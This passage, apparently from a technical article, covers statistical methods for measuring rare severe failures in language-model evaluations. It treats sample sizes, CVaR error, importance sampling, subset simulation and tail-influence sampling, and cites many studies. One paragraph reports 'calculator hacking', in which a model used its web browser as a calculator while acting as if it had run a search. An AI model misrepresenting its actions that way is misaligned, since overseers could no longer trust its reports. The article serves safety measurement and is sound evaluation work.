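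These figures are optimistic because they assume the team knows the baseline rate exactly. If it has to estimate the baseline from an equally large batch, both counts are noisy, and by a normal approximation it needs about 18 expected severe outcomes, or 9,000 responses in each batch. The studies described earlier used far fewer. Yang and colleagues tested each checkpoint on 1,000 prompts, SHARP used 901, and Gupta and colleagues generated Bloom transcripts in sets of 100.

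### A batch with no severe outcomes

A batch with no severe outcomes sets an upper limit on their true rate. If that rate is p, the chance that n responses include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n responses without a severe outcome give 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

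For 500 responses with no severe outcomes, the limit is 0.6%, three times the baseline rate, so a clean batch can't rule out a doubled rate. It is some evidence against one, since 37% of batches are clean at the baseline rate and 14% at double that rate. Lowering the limit to 0.2% takes 1,500 clean responses, and a policy's true rate must be well below 0.2% to produce them reliably. A policy with a true rate of 0.1% would produce 1,500 clean responses only 22% of the time.

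*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations with an AI agent. If 150 conversations in a row contain no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The paper adds two conditions that also apply to monitoring. The team has to fix n in advance, because checking after every conversation makes the 95% confidence level only approximate, and the mix of tasks must not change.

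Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a test of 520 prompts finds none. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance. Making the clean result ten times less likely at the higher rate would take about 4,600 prompts. The general formula is

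n ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p − p′)

where p is the higher rate, p′ the lower one, and τ the likelihood ratio that the team wants to reach, here 0.1. If the lower rate is always half the higher one, the required n doubles each time the rates halve.

If a harm occurs on 1% of prompts, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of missing it, and many public benchmarks are larger than that. Kaur compared eight existing test suites with the required sample sizes and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

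An empty tail can look like good behaviour when the batch is just too small to contain rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models behave when a tool fails at rare, random moments. At the three lowest failure rates, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, the experiment had 90 groups of 50 trials, and none contained a failure. The chance that a group of n trials has no failures at rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which predicts about 88 empty groups out of 90, so the result reflected the number of trials, not the models. The paper recommends checking event counts at the rarest rates before interpreting any curve drawn through them.

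### OpenAI's deployment simulation

An obvious way to see more of the tail is to score more responses, and OpenAI has done this on a scale that few others could match. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind was the forecast of its rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, including about 700,000 for GPT-5.4.

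With samples this large, many forecasts were useful. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a category of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases.

The measured rates for the rarest categories still depend on a handful of events. One of the 12 successful forecasts concerned extremist content, whose measured rate fell from 2.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.1 to 0.8 for GPT-5.2. Each rate came from about 200,000 conversations, so the count fell from roughly four cases to two. Two models with identical rates would split six cases at least that unevenly 69% of the time. The forecast may well have been right, but six cases are too few to confirm it.

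Before the GPT-5.4 test, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their search to find it reliably. They assumed that the search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new kinds. The required rate was 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations. The average has to be well above ten for the actual count to reach ten almost every time.

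OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The earlier releases had samples of about 200,000, so a behaviour at that rate would have one expected case and would be absent 37% of the time, like the severe outcomes in a batch of 500. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, and they recommend other tests designed for rare failures.

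Outside researchers have less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. They note that a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which follows from the rule of three.

More data doesn't fix every error either. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. At that rate, 700,000 conversations contain about 250 cases, so chance can't explain the gap. Williams and colleagues attribute most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

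### Repeated responses to one prompt

Sampling several responses to each prompt is an easy way to enlarge a batch, but responses to the same prompt are not independent. If a prompt is confusing, most of its responses may go wrong together.

Suppose the model produces a severe outcome half the time on one prompt in 250 and never on the others, for an overall rate of 0.2%. A batch with one response to each of 500 random prompts behaves as in the first table. A batch with ten responses to each of 50 random prompts also has 500 responses and one expected severe outcome, but 82% of such batches contain none because they miss the bad prompts. Most of the rest contain about five. An alarm set at four or more severe outcomes therefore fires falsely 15% of the time instead of 2%.

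Using the same 50 prompts at every checkpoint, as the monitoring routine above does, removes this source of false alarms because the set always contains the same bad prompts, if any. But the results then describe only those 50 prompts, and there is an 82% chance that the set contains no bad prompts.

A valid margin of error has to treat the prompt as the unit. SHARP's bootstrap does this by redrawing whole prompts. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) tests whether conversations lose information when software translates them from one company's model interface to another's. For some results, it similarly bootstraps over the 51 original request types, even though each type produces many test cases.

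### The error in the quantile and in CVaR

So far the argument has concerned counts of severe outcomes. The sceptic can make the same case against the quantile and CVaR using their estimation variance, which measures how much a statistic would change if the team drew another batch from the same policy. Its square root is the standard error. For large batches of independent responses, the variance of the α-quantile is approximately

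α(1 − α) / (n f²)

where f is the density of scores at the quantile, meaning the fraction of responses per point of score around there. The first part, α(1 − α)/n, is the variance of the share of responses that fall below the true quantile. Dividing by f² converts an error in that share into an error in score.

For α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the share of sampled responses below the true quantile has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. An error of that size shifts the estimated quantile by 0.07 score points if each score point near the quantile contains 10% of responses, and by 0.7 score points if it contains only 1%. The estimate is therefore noisiest where scores are sparse, as they usually are in the lower tail.

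In extreme cases, the estimate of a quantile improves very slowly with more data. In *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016) study distributions whose density falls to zero at the quantile. If the density near the quantile is proportional to the squared distance from it, the estimate's error shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 64 times as many responses. They prove that the error in CVaR still halves with four times as many responses, provided that the scores in the tail have a finite variance.

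Integer scores have no density, and the quantile either stays the same or jumps between batches. In the original example, it is 6 in practically every batch of 1,000. If exactly 5% of responses scored 4 or less, the quantile would be 4 in about half the batches and 6 in the other half.

For CVaR, Zwingmann and Holzmann's result is that the variance equals that of (q − X)₊ / α, divided by n. Here (q − X)₊ is again the shortfall of a score X below the quantile q. The average shortfall is α(q − C), with C the CVaR, and the average squared shortfall is α(V + (q − C)²), with V the variance of the scores inside the tail. Subtracting the square of the first from the second and dividing by α²n gives

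[V + (1 − α)(q − C)²] / (αn)

The denominator is the number of responses in the tail, so a 5% CVaR from 1,000 responses is about as precise as an average over 50 responses. V reflects how much those responses differ in severity. The other term accounts for batch-to-batch variation in the number of responses below the true quantile, and this term grows with the distance between the quantile and the CVaR. Chen and colleagues' recipe, which replaces every score above the quantile with the quantile, estimates the same variance.

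For scores that follow a bell curve, the formulas give the following costs relative to the mean.

| Statistic | Standard error, relative to the mean's | Responses needed for the mean's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 2.1 times | 4.5 times as many |
| 5% CVaR | 2.5 times | 6.1 times as many |
| 1% quantile | 3.7 times | 14 times as many |
| 1% CVaR | 4.6 times | 21 times as many |

If a policy gets worse by the same amount on every response, all of these statistics fall equally, and the mean detects the fall with the fewest responses.

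The original batch of 1,000 has V = 1.59, q = 6 and C = 5.08, so the standard error of its 5% CVaR is

√((1.59 + 0.95 × 0.92²) / 50) = 0.22

When severe outcomes became five times as common, the CVaR fell by 0.48, twenty times as much as the mean. But the CVaR's standard error is larger in the second batch, at 0.34, and if the batches are independent, the difference between their CVaRs has a standard error of 0.40. The fall is therefore only 1.2 standard errors, below the 1.64 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The mean fell by 0.6 standard errors, so relative to noise, the CVaR's fall is only twice the mean's.

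The plain count of severe outcomes does better than either, rising from two to ten, or 2.3 standard errors. CVaR does worse than the count because the extra 1s were previously 4s. Each one lowers the sum of the tail scores by three points, while a random extra 1 in place of an ordinary answer lowers it by five.

The margin of error is also unreliable. In 37% of batches of 500, the original policy produces no score of 1. A typical batch without a 1 has nine fours and forty sixes, which gives a 5% CVaR of 5.28 and an estimated standard error of 0.24. The true values are 5.08 and 0.31, so such a batch makes the tail look better than it is and the estimate look more precise than it is. The bootstrap can't correct this, because it only redraws scores that are already in the batch.

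CVaR estimates also tend to be too high on average. In the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, CVaR is the highest value that any threshold η can give, and the estimate uses whichever threshold gives the highest value on that batch's scores. The policy with 1% ones and 1% fours has a true 1% CVaR of 1.0, but the average estimate over many batches of 1,000 is about 1.4. When a batch contains fewer than ten ones, its lowest ten scores include fours, which raise the estimate, but having more than ten ones can't lower it below 1.0.

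The variance formula also fails for this policy. With tied scores, the cutoff has to fall strictly inside a block of equal scores, as Bourigault and colleagues assume. If it falls exactly at the edge, the errors may not follow a bell curve. For reward models with no lowest score, V may be enormous or infinite. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, could bound the quantile's error without assuming anything about how quickly extreme values become rarer, but they needed such an assumption to bound the error in CVaR.

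### The minimum and small worst-k averages

When k is a fixed fraction of the batch, the worst-k average is a CVaR and has the same variance, with k in place of αn:

[V + (1 − k/n)(q − C)²] / k

If k stays at 5 as the batch grows, the denominator also stays at 5, so extra responses don't make the average more reliable relative to the spread of the tail it covers. The bell-curve approximation is also poor when k is this small, so it is better to work out the possible results directly.

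Of batches of 500 from the original policy, 63% have a minimum score of 1 and nearly all the others have a minimum of 4. A dashboard showing the minimum would keep switching between the two values even though nothing had changed.

The worst-5 average varies almost as much. In a batch of 1,000, it is 4 if no score is 1, and it falls by 0.6 for each score of 1, up to five such scores.

| Scores of 1 in the batch | Probability | Worst-5 average |
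|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 27% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.6 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 1.0 |

In the earlier example, the worst-5 average fell to 1.0 when severe outcomes became five times as common. An unchanged policy produces the same average in about one batch in twenty.

For continuous scores, the quantile of the lowest score is just as uncertain. The share of the policy's outputs that would score below the batch minimum averages about 1/n, with a standard deviation almost as large. For the k-th lowest score, the relative error in this share is roughly 1/√k, or 45% for k = 5 and 14% for k = 50. Reading the five worst outputs is still useful, but their average score is too noisy to plot as a trend.

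### When CVaR only rescales the mean

There is one situation in which CVaR adds nothing at any sample size. Bourigault and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers the case described earlier, in which fewer than a fraction α of outcomes fall short of the maximum score. Their formula is

CVaR(α) = (mean − (1 − α) × M) / α

with M the maximum. It holds because the outcomes outside the tail are all perfect and contribute (1 − α) × M to the mean, so subtracting that amount leaves the tail's contribution, and dividing by α turns it into an average.

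A judge that only passes or fails an answer makes the algebra short. Suppose a pass scores 10, a failure scores 1, and a fraction p of answers fail. Then

mean = 10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 10 − 9p

If p is less than α, the tail consists of the failures, with total weight p, and passes with weight α − p:

CVaR(α) = (1 × p + 10 × (α − p)) / α = 10 − 9p/α

Putting 10 − 9p into the formula above gives the same result. With α = 0.05, a rise in p from 1% to 2% lowers the mean from 9.91 to 9.82 and the CVaR from 8.2 to 6.4. The CVaR falls twenty times as far, but its standard error is also twenty times as large. In batches of 500, the baseline standard errors are 0.040 for the mean and 0.80 for the CVaR, so both falls are 2.2 standard errors. A chart of the CVaR would look more dramatic than a chart of the mean, but both would show only the number of failures.

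Choosing a smaller α doesn't help with this judge. Once α is below p, the tail contains only failures, so CVaR stays at 1 even if the failure rate rises. A team using a pass-or-fail judge therefore has no reason to compute CVaR.

With a finer scale, a smaller α can avoid the equivalence, but it leaves fewer responses to average. A 1% tail of 500 responses contains only five. Bourigault and colleagues encountered this problem in tests on financial questions, where sampling plans that favoured the situations with the most influence on the mean did as well as plans aimed at the tail, and usually better.

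### When CVaR is more sensitive than the mean

The best reply to the sceptic is that the mean is noisy too, and much of its noise comes from ordinary answers that nobody is worried about. Suppose a judge gives good answers 10 if they have headings and bullet points and 6 if they don't. Half of the good answers have them. The remaining 1% of all answers are severe outcomes and score 1. The 5% CVaR of this policy is (1 × 1 + 4 × 6) / 5 = 5.

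The numbers of tens and sixes vary from batch to batch, which causes most of the noise in the mean. This variation has no effect on CVaR, because sixes fill the rest of the tail whether the batch has 450 or 550 of them.

Suppose this policy gets worse in one of two ways. In the first, severe outcomes double to 2%. In the second, they stay at 1%, but another 2% of answers drop from 6 to 3, which is bad but not severe. The table gives the change in each statistic between two independent batches of 1,000, divided by its standard error.

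| | Mean | Severe-outcome count | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe outcomes rise from 1% to 2% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2% of answers drop from 6 to 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.3 |

CVaR detects both changes at the one-sided 5% level if the results come out as expected, while the mean detects neither. In the first case, the mean would need about six times as many responses to match CVaR. CVaR ties with the count there, because the only scores in its tail are ones and sixes. In the second case, only CVaR gives a clear signal, since changes above the count's threshold don't affect it.

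The sceptic can fairly object that this example keeps ordinary variation out of the tail by design. On a bell curve, the worst 5% are mostly ordinary answers with unlucky scores, so their variation affects CVaR too. The sceptic is also right about very rare events. A 5% CVaR from 1,000 responses can detect a change that affects 2% of answers but has little chance of detecting one that affects 0.02%. Whether an ordinary batch is enough therefore depends on the spread of ordinary scores and the change the team wants to catch. A team can check this before training by lowering some scores in the reference batch to imitate that change, then comparing the shift in each statistic with its standard error.

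## Sampling aimed at severe outcomes

An ordinary batch of 500 responses from the policy in the running example contains about one severe outcome. A team that knows roughly where the failures happen can sample there more often, then correct the estimate for the oversampling.

Suppose all the severe outcomes come from questions about medication. These make up 5% of prompts, and the policy fails on 4% of them, so the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%. If the team scores 250 medication questions and 250 others, it can expect ten severe outcomes, compared with one in an ordinary batch of 500. Medication questions are ten times as common in this batch as in the full set of prompts, so each of their answers gets a weight of 0.1. The estimated rate is still 10 × 0.1 / 500 = 0.2%, but its standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.06 percentage points. An ordinary batch would need about 5,200 responses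 to match that. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) traces this kind of correction to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual responses. Take a single prompt. The target, which is the model under test, gives response x with probability p(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the judge marks x as a severe outcome and 0 otherwise. The rate P is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible responses. A second model, called the proposal, gives x with probability q(x), and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

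P = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the proposal. The estimate from k such responses is therefore

P̂ = (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The ratio w(x) is the weight of a response. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every severe response that the target can. A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so computing the weight requires each token's probability under both models.

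Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 responses, while the proposal fails in 10% of responses and produces the same mix of failures. Every failure then has weight 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. A batch of 500 responses from the proposal contains about 50 failures. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.01%, with a standard error of 13% of that value. A batch of 500 from the target would contain no failures 95% of the time, and sampling from the target would take about 555,000 responses to reach the same precision.

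The ideal proposal would produce only severe responses, in the same relative proportions as the target. Every weight would then equal P, and a single response would give the exact answer, but nobody can build this model without already knowing P. Training a model to approximate it is also hard, because ordinary sampling yields on average only one severe response per 1/P responses, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

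Proposals used in practice produce the wrong mix of failures. For example, half of the target's failures may be blunt and half subtle, while the proposal produces mostly blunt ones.

| | Rate in target | Rate in proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt failures | 0.005% | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Subtle failures | 0.005% | 0.001% | 5 |

In 99.5% of batches of 500, no subtle failure appears. The estimate is then about 0.005%, half the true rate, and it looks precise because all the observed weights are equal. In the remaining batches, a single subtle failure adds 5 / 500 = 1%, which makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The average over all batches is still correct, but the proposal's standard error is 0.071 percentage points, worse than the 0.045 for ordinary sampling.

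The usual protection is to draw half the responses from the target itself. Every response is then at least half as likely as it is under the target, so no weight can exceed 2, and the variance can be at most about twice that of ordinary sampling. Here the weight of a subtle failure falls from 5 to 1.7, but the batch will still usually miss the subtle failures.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues tested importance sampling on five open-weight chat models. For each target model, they sampled from a proposal, a version of the model altered to fail more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but they are less like the target's own, which raises the variance of the estimate. The team therefore tuned the proposal on a tenth of the prompts. They also mixed the proposal with the target at each token, so that it could produce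 any response the target could. Mixing by token limits the importance weights much less tightly than mixing whole responses, because the ratios for successive tokens multiply.

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 ordinary responses to each of 313 harmful requests as a reference. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74%. With 1,000 responses per request from the proposal distribution, most estimates were close to the reference. They report that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that it could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 responses.

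The evidence is better for failure rates around one in 1,000, where the reference contains about ten failures per request. At one in 10,000, it contains one on average, and 37% of requests would have none. The comparison excludes those requests, and the rest would average 1.6 failures, so the reference overestimates the failure rate at that level. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion for Phi-4. No feasible sample could check that estimate, and a proposal that missed the model's usual way of failing could produce a similar one.

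A precise failure rate for one prompt may also be a poor estimate of the rate for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated failure rate from about one in a million to 19%.

The same weights can be used to estimate CVaR. In the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, a weighted average over the proposal's responses replaces the ordinary average of shortfalls below η. This would probably help little at α = 0.05 if the proposal is built to produce one-in-10,000 failures, because most of the worst 5% of responses are much milder.

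Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, present a newer method that samples only from the target model, without a second model. It pauses generation at intervals and shifts sampling effort towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. When methods of this kind copy a partial response, they split its weight among the copies, so the total probability stays correct.

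### Subset simulation

Subset simulation comes from structural engineering, where it estimates the chance that a building or bridge will fail. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For the policy in the running example, 10% of responses score 6 or less. Of those, a fifth score 4 or less, and a tenth of that group score 1. The rate of severe outcomes is the product:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

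Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. Samples from the later groups are hard to get, however, because an ordinary batch contains few responses that score 4 or less. Subset simulation starts from the worst cases found so far and makes small random changes to them, keeping a change only if the new case is also below the current cutoff. Each cutoff is usually set so that a fixed share of the current sample, between 10% and 30%, falls beyond it (*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, 2026).

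Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply this to language models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using a tool called RareTrap. One failure they study is a response of 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power. The score is the response's length with its sign reversed, so longer responses score lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the calculation went as follows.

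1. RareTrap drew 1,000 random prompts and recorded the length of each response. The longest 10% had at least 878 tokens.
2. Starting from those 100 prompts, it made 900 altered ones. If an altered prompt also led to at least 878 tokens, it joined the sample. If not, the previous prompt counted again. The longest 10% of this new sample had at least 1,719 tokens, which puts them in the worst 1% overall.
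3. Another round gave a cutoff of 8,118 tokens for the worst 0.1%.
4. In the last sample, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%, or about one prompt in 3,000, and it took 3,700 queries. The same number of ordinary queries would have produced 1.2 such responses on average, and none 29% of the time.

The advantage grows as events become rarer. *SCARCE* (2026), which also uses subset simulation, notes that the total number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/P rather than with 1/P. With steps of 0.1, an event with a probability of one in a million takes six levels, or 5,500 queries in RareTrap's set-up. If the samples at each level were independent, each level's estimated probability would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of all six would have a relative error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need over 18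 million queries to match that error. The real error is larger because altered prompts resemble the ones they came from. If the first 100 prompts all represent one kind of failure, later levels may never include another.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four configurations, running RareTrap five times in each. The average estimate was within the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these checks.

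The RareTrap paper also warns against reading its results as failure rates in deployment. RareTrap generates its 40-token prompts from random numbers and a small language model's vocabulary, rather than sampling what users ask. Changing the small model changes the prompts, which sometimes has a large effect on the results. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary but to only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. The tool is better suited to comparing models on the same prompts. On the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the estimated rates for ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

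The method also needs a score that worsens gradually on the way to the severe outcome, as length does. A pass-or-fail judge has no intermediate cutoffs, and a 1-to-10 scale has few. Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias the estimate at each level, which RareTrap doesn't correct for. A finer score can guide the search instead, with the judge used only to decide what counts as severe. *SCARCE* stresses that the last level must be the true failure event, because otherwise the product estimates the probability of a different event.

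RareTrap reports event probabilities, but its intermediate samples can also be used to estimate CVaR. The second-round sample consists of cases from the worst 10%, so its average score is an estimate of the 10% CVaR, and the average score in the third round is an estimate of the 1% CVaR.

### Neyman allocation and the pilot

The half-and-half split between medication questions and other prompts was a guess. Neyman worked out the best split for surveys in 1934. If a group makes up a share W of all prompts and its outcomes have standard deviation s, then n responses from it contribute W²s²/n to the variance of the overall estimate. For a fixed total number of responses, that variance is smallest when each group's n is proportional to W × s.

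Suppose the other prompts do fail, once in 10,000 responses. The products of prompt share and standard deviation are 0.05 × 0.196 = 0.0098 for medication questions and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for the rest, so the guess was almost exactly right. But the team has to know the standard deviations first, and would naturally estimate them from a pilot, a small preliminary sample from each group. A pilot of 100 responses to the other prompts would contain no failures 99% of the time. In that case, their estimated standard deviation would be zero, and Neyman's rule would allocate no further responses to that group, which makes up 95% of all prompts.

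*TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as results come in. It warns that very small pilots and heavy tails can distort the allocation, and recommends a minimum quota for each group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids a pilot on the target model by estimating the spread from another model's answers. That probably helps less with rare failures, which the other model may not share.

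### Tail-influence sampling

A response affects the CVaR estimate only through its shortfall below the quantile, (q − X)₊, so variation among scores above the quantile doesn't matter. In a single-turn evaluation, the number of responses sampled for each prompt should therefore be proportional to the prompt's share of the evaluation times the standard deviation of its shortfalls. If the quantile is 6, a prompt whose answers score between 7 and 10 needs no extra responses. Neither does a prompt whose answers always score 1, because a single response gives its shortfall. The extra responses should go to prompts whose shortfalls vary, such as those that score below 6 only some of the time.

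Bourigault and colleagues extend this to agents and other multi-step workflows. Most complete runs never reach the step where the failure occurs. If an evaluator can restart the workflow from a chosen state, for example just after a tool has returned a wrong value, it can sample what happens next without waiting for a run to reach that state. Their method, tail-influence sampling, sets how many queries each state gets.

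1. A pilot takes the same number of queries from each state and uses them to build a rough model of the whole workflow.
2. The method uses this model to calculate how much each pilot outcome would change the final CVaR. The standard deviation of these effects is the state's influence score. If a state can occur at several stages of a run, the method adds up the effects at all stages before taking the standard deviation.
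3. New queries go to the states in proportion to their influence scores, apart from a small share that the method divides equally.
4. The CVaR estimate uses only the new queries, although the pilot counts towards the budget.

One of their constructed examples has ten equally common states. The first gives a return of 0 a tenth of the time and 5/9 otherwise, and the other nine give 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chance. All ten have the same mean and variance. The 10% quantile over all outcomes is 1/3, and only the first state can give a return below it. Sending all the queries to that state would cut the variance of the estimate to a tenth of what an equal split gives. In simulations with 400 queries per state, tail-influence sampling reduced the mean squared error to 0.16 times that of an equal split.

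When all ten states had the same distribution of outcomes, with a 1% chance of a 0, splitting the queries equally was the best choice. Tail-influence sampling had 4.3 times the error of an equal split. The pilot drew 101 outcomes from each state, so it had a 36% chance of missing the 0 in any given state. A state with no zeros in the pilot looks harmless, so it gets few further queries.

To guard against this, Bourigault and colleagues average the influence-based shares with shares based on how often runs visit each state. This defensive mixture, which they call anchored sampling, gives each state at least half of what either rule would, so for large samples its variance is at most about twice that of the better rule. Drawing half the responses from the target in importance sampling gives the same bound. In the two simulations above, anchored sampling had 0.27 and 1.5 times the error of an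 equal split.

On CliffWalking, a standard test in which an agent crosses a slippery grid beside a cliff, the plain method's mean squared error was 41% lower than that of an allocation based on estimated visits and 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same number of steps. It was only 18% lower than that of an allocation based on each state's influence on the mean, so part of the advantage is unrelated to the tail.

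Language models were a harder case. In one test, six models each answered 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and then reviewed their own answers five times. Each state consisted of the latest answer and the model's stated confidence, which gave 91 restartable prompts per question. The table shows the mean squared error of the 10% CVaR estimate relative to that of an equal split.

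| Model | Plain tail influence | Estimated visits | Complete runs | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.057 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.49 | 0.113 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 0.15 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.070 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.21 | 0.138 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.41 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| GLM-4-32B | 1.77 | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |

The plain method was worse than an equal split for two models and worse than following visits for all six. A larger budget did not reliably help. For GLM-4-32B, the ratio rose from 1.02 with 50 queries per state to 1.77 with 400. Bourigault and colleagues replayed the pilots for Qwen3-4B and found that a single neglected state could account for nearly all the error.

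Anchored sampling fixed this, but an equal split is a weak baseline. Complete runs, which require no restarting, did almost as well for some models. The error of anchored sampling ranged from 35% below that of complete runs to 2% above it. The researchers also simulated the queries by drawing from response probabilities they had recorded in advance, so the experiment did not measure the cost of live calls.

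The next test used 50 new questions from FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports, and the anchored design was fixed beforehand. Each model picked one of eight candidate answers and reviewed its choice twice. With 100 to 200 queries per state, anchored sampling had about a tenth of the error of an equal split for Qwen3-4B and between a fifth and a third for Phi-4-mini. The plain method was not clearly different from an equal split in seven of eight comparisons. For Phi-4-mini, anchored sampling also beat complete runs at the larger budgets. When each run took six calls instead of three, complete runs had 2.4 to 3.4 times the error of anchored sampling at 400 queries. Complete runs remained better for Qwen3-4B, whose mistakes were so rare that on many questions CVaR only rescaled the mean.

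Bourigault and colleagues use the pilot to decide whether to aim sampling at the tail. They compare the shares that tail influence and mean influence would give each state. If half the sum of the absolute differences is at least 0.21, they use anchored sampling. Otherwise, they combine visits with mean influence. This rule picked the better design, or one not clearly worse, in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven mistakes involved Qwen3-4B on FinQA, where failures were too rare for the pilot to measure the difference properly.

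### Repeated evaluation of selected prompts

Sometimes a team mainly wants to find failures so it can fix them. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, study which prompts to sample more when the first few responses look fine. They ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench on two small models, collecting five responses per prompt and then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

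| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, so five responses per prompt were enough to measure it. But they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and most of those on which Gemma could.

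Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the five-response run, using the text of each prompt and a numerical representation of its meaning. They then used it to rank the prompts that had shown no failures. Some of these were hidden failures, meaning prompts that failed only in the longer run. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with about 10% expected from a random selection of the same size. Ranking the prompts by their similarity to the five most similar known failures achieved much of this gain without a trained classifier, finding 24.0% for Qwen and 16.8% for Gemma.

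Prompts ranked outside the top 10% can't be assumed safe, since they included about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures. The judge's mistakes also matter more as the number of responses per prompt grows. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 14% of safe prompts will have at least one flag after 150 responses. In a check of 200 responses, the judge agreed with a human on 80%, so someone has to read the flagged responses before counting them as failures.

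The results don't give a failure rate either. The classifier's scores are not calibrated probabilities, and prompts outside the top 10% have no chance of selection, so no weighting can correct for leaving them out. Adding a random sample of the rest would solve this. For Qwen, the top 10% is 493 prompts, of which 201 failed. A random 5% of the other 4,430 would be about 222 prompts with about 29 failures, each given a weight of 20. The estimated total would be about 201 + 589 = 790 failing prompts, with a standard error of around 100. The random sample would require a little under half as many responses as testing the top 10%.

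### Access and use during training

| Method | Access it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities from the target and the proposal | Probability of a severe outcome for each prompt |
| Subset simulation | Queries only, with a graded score and prompts that can vary in small steps | Probability of a severe outcome over a defined set of prompts |
| Tail-influence sampling | States from which the evaluator can restart | CVaR of complete runs |
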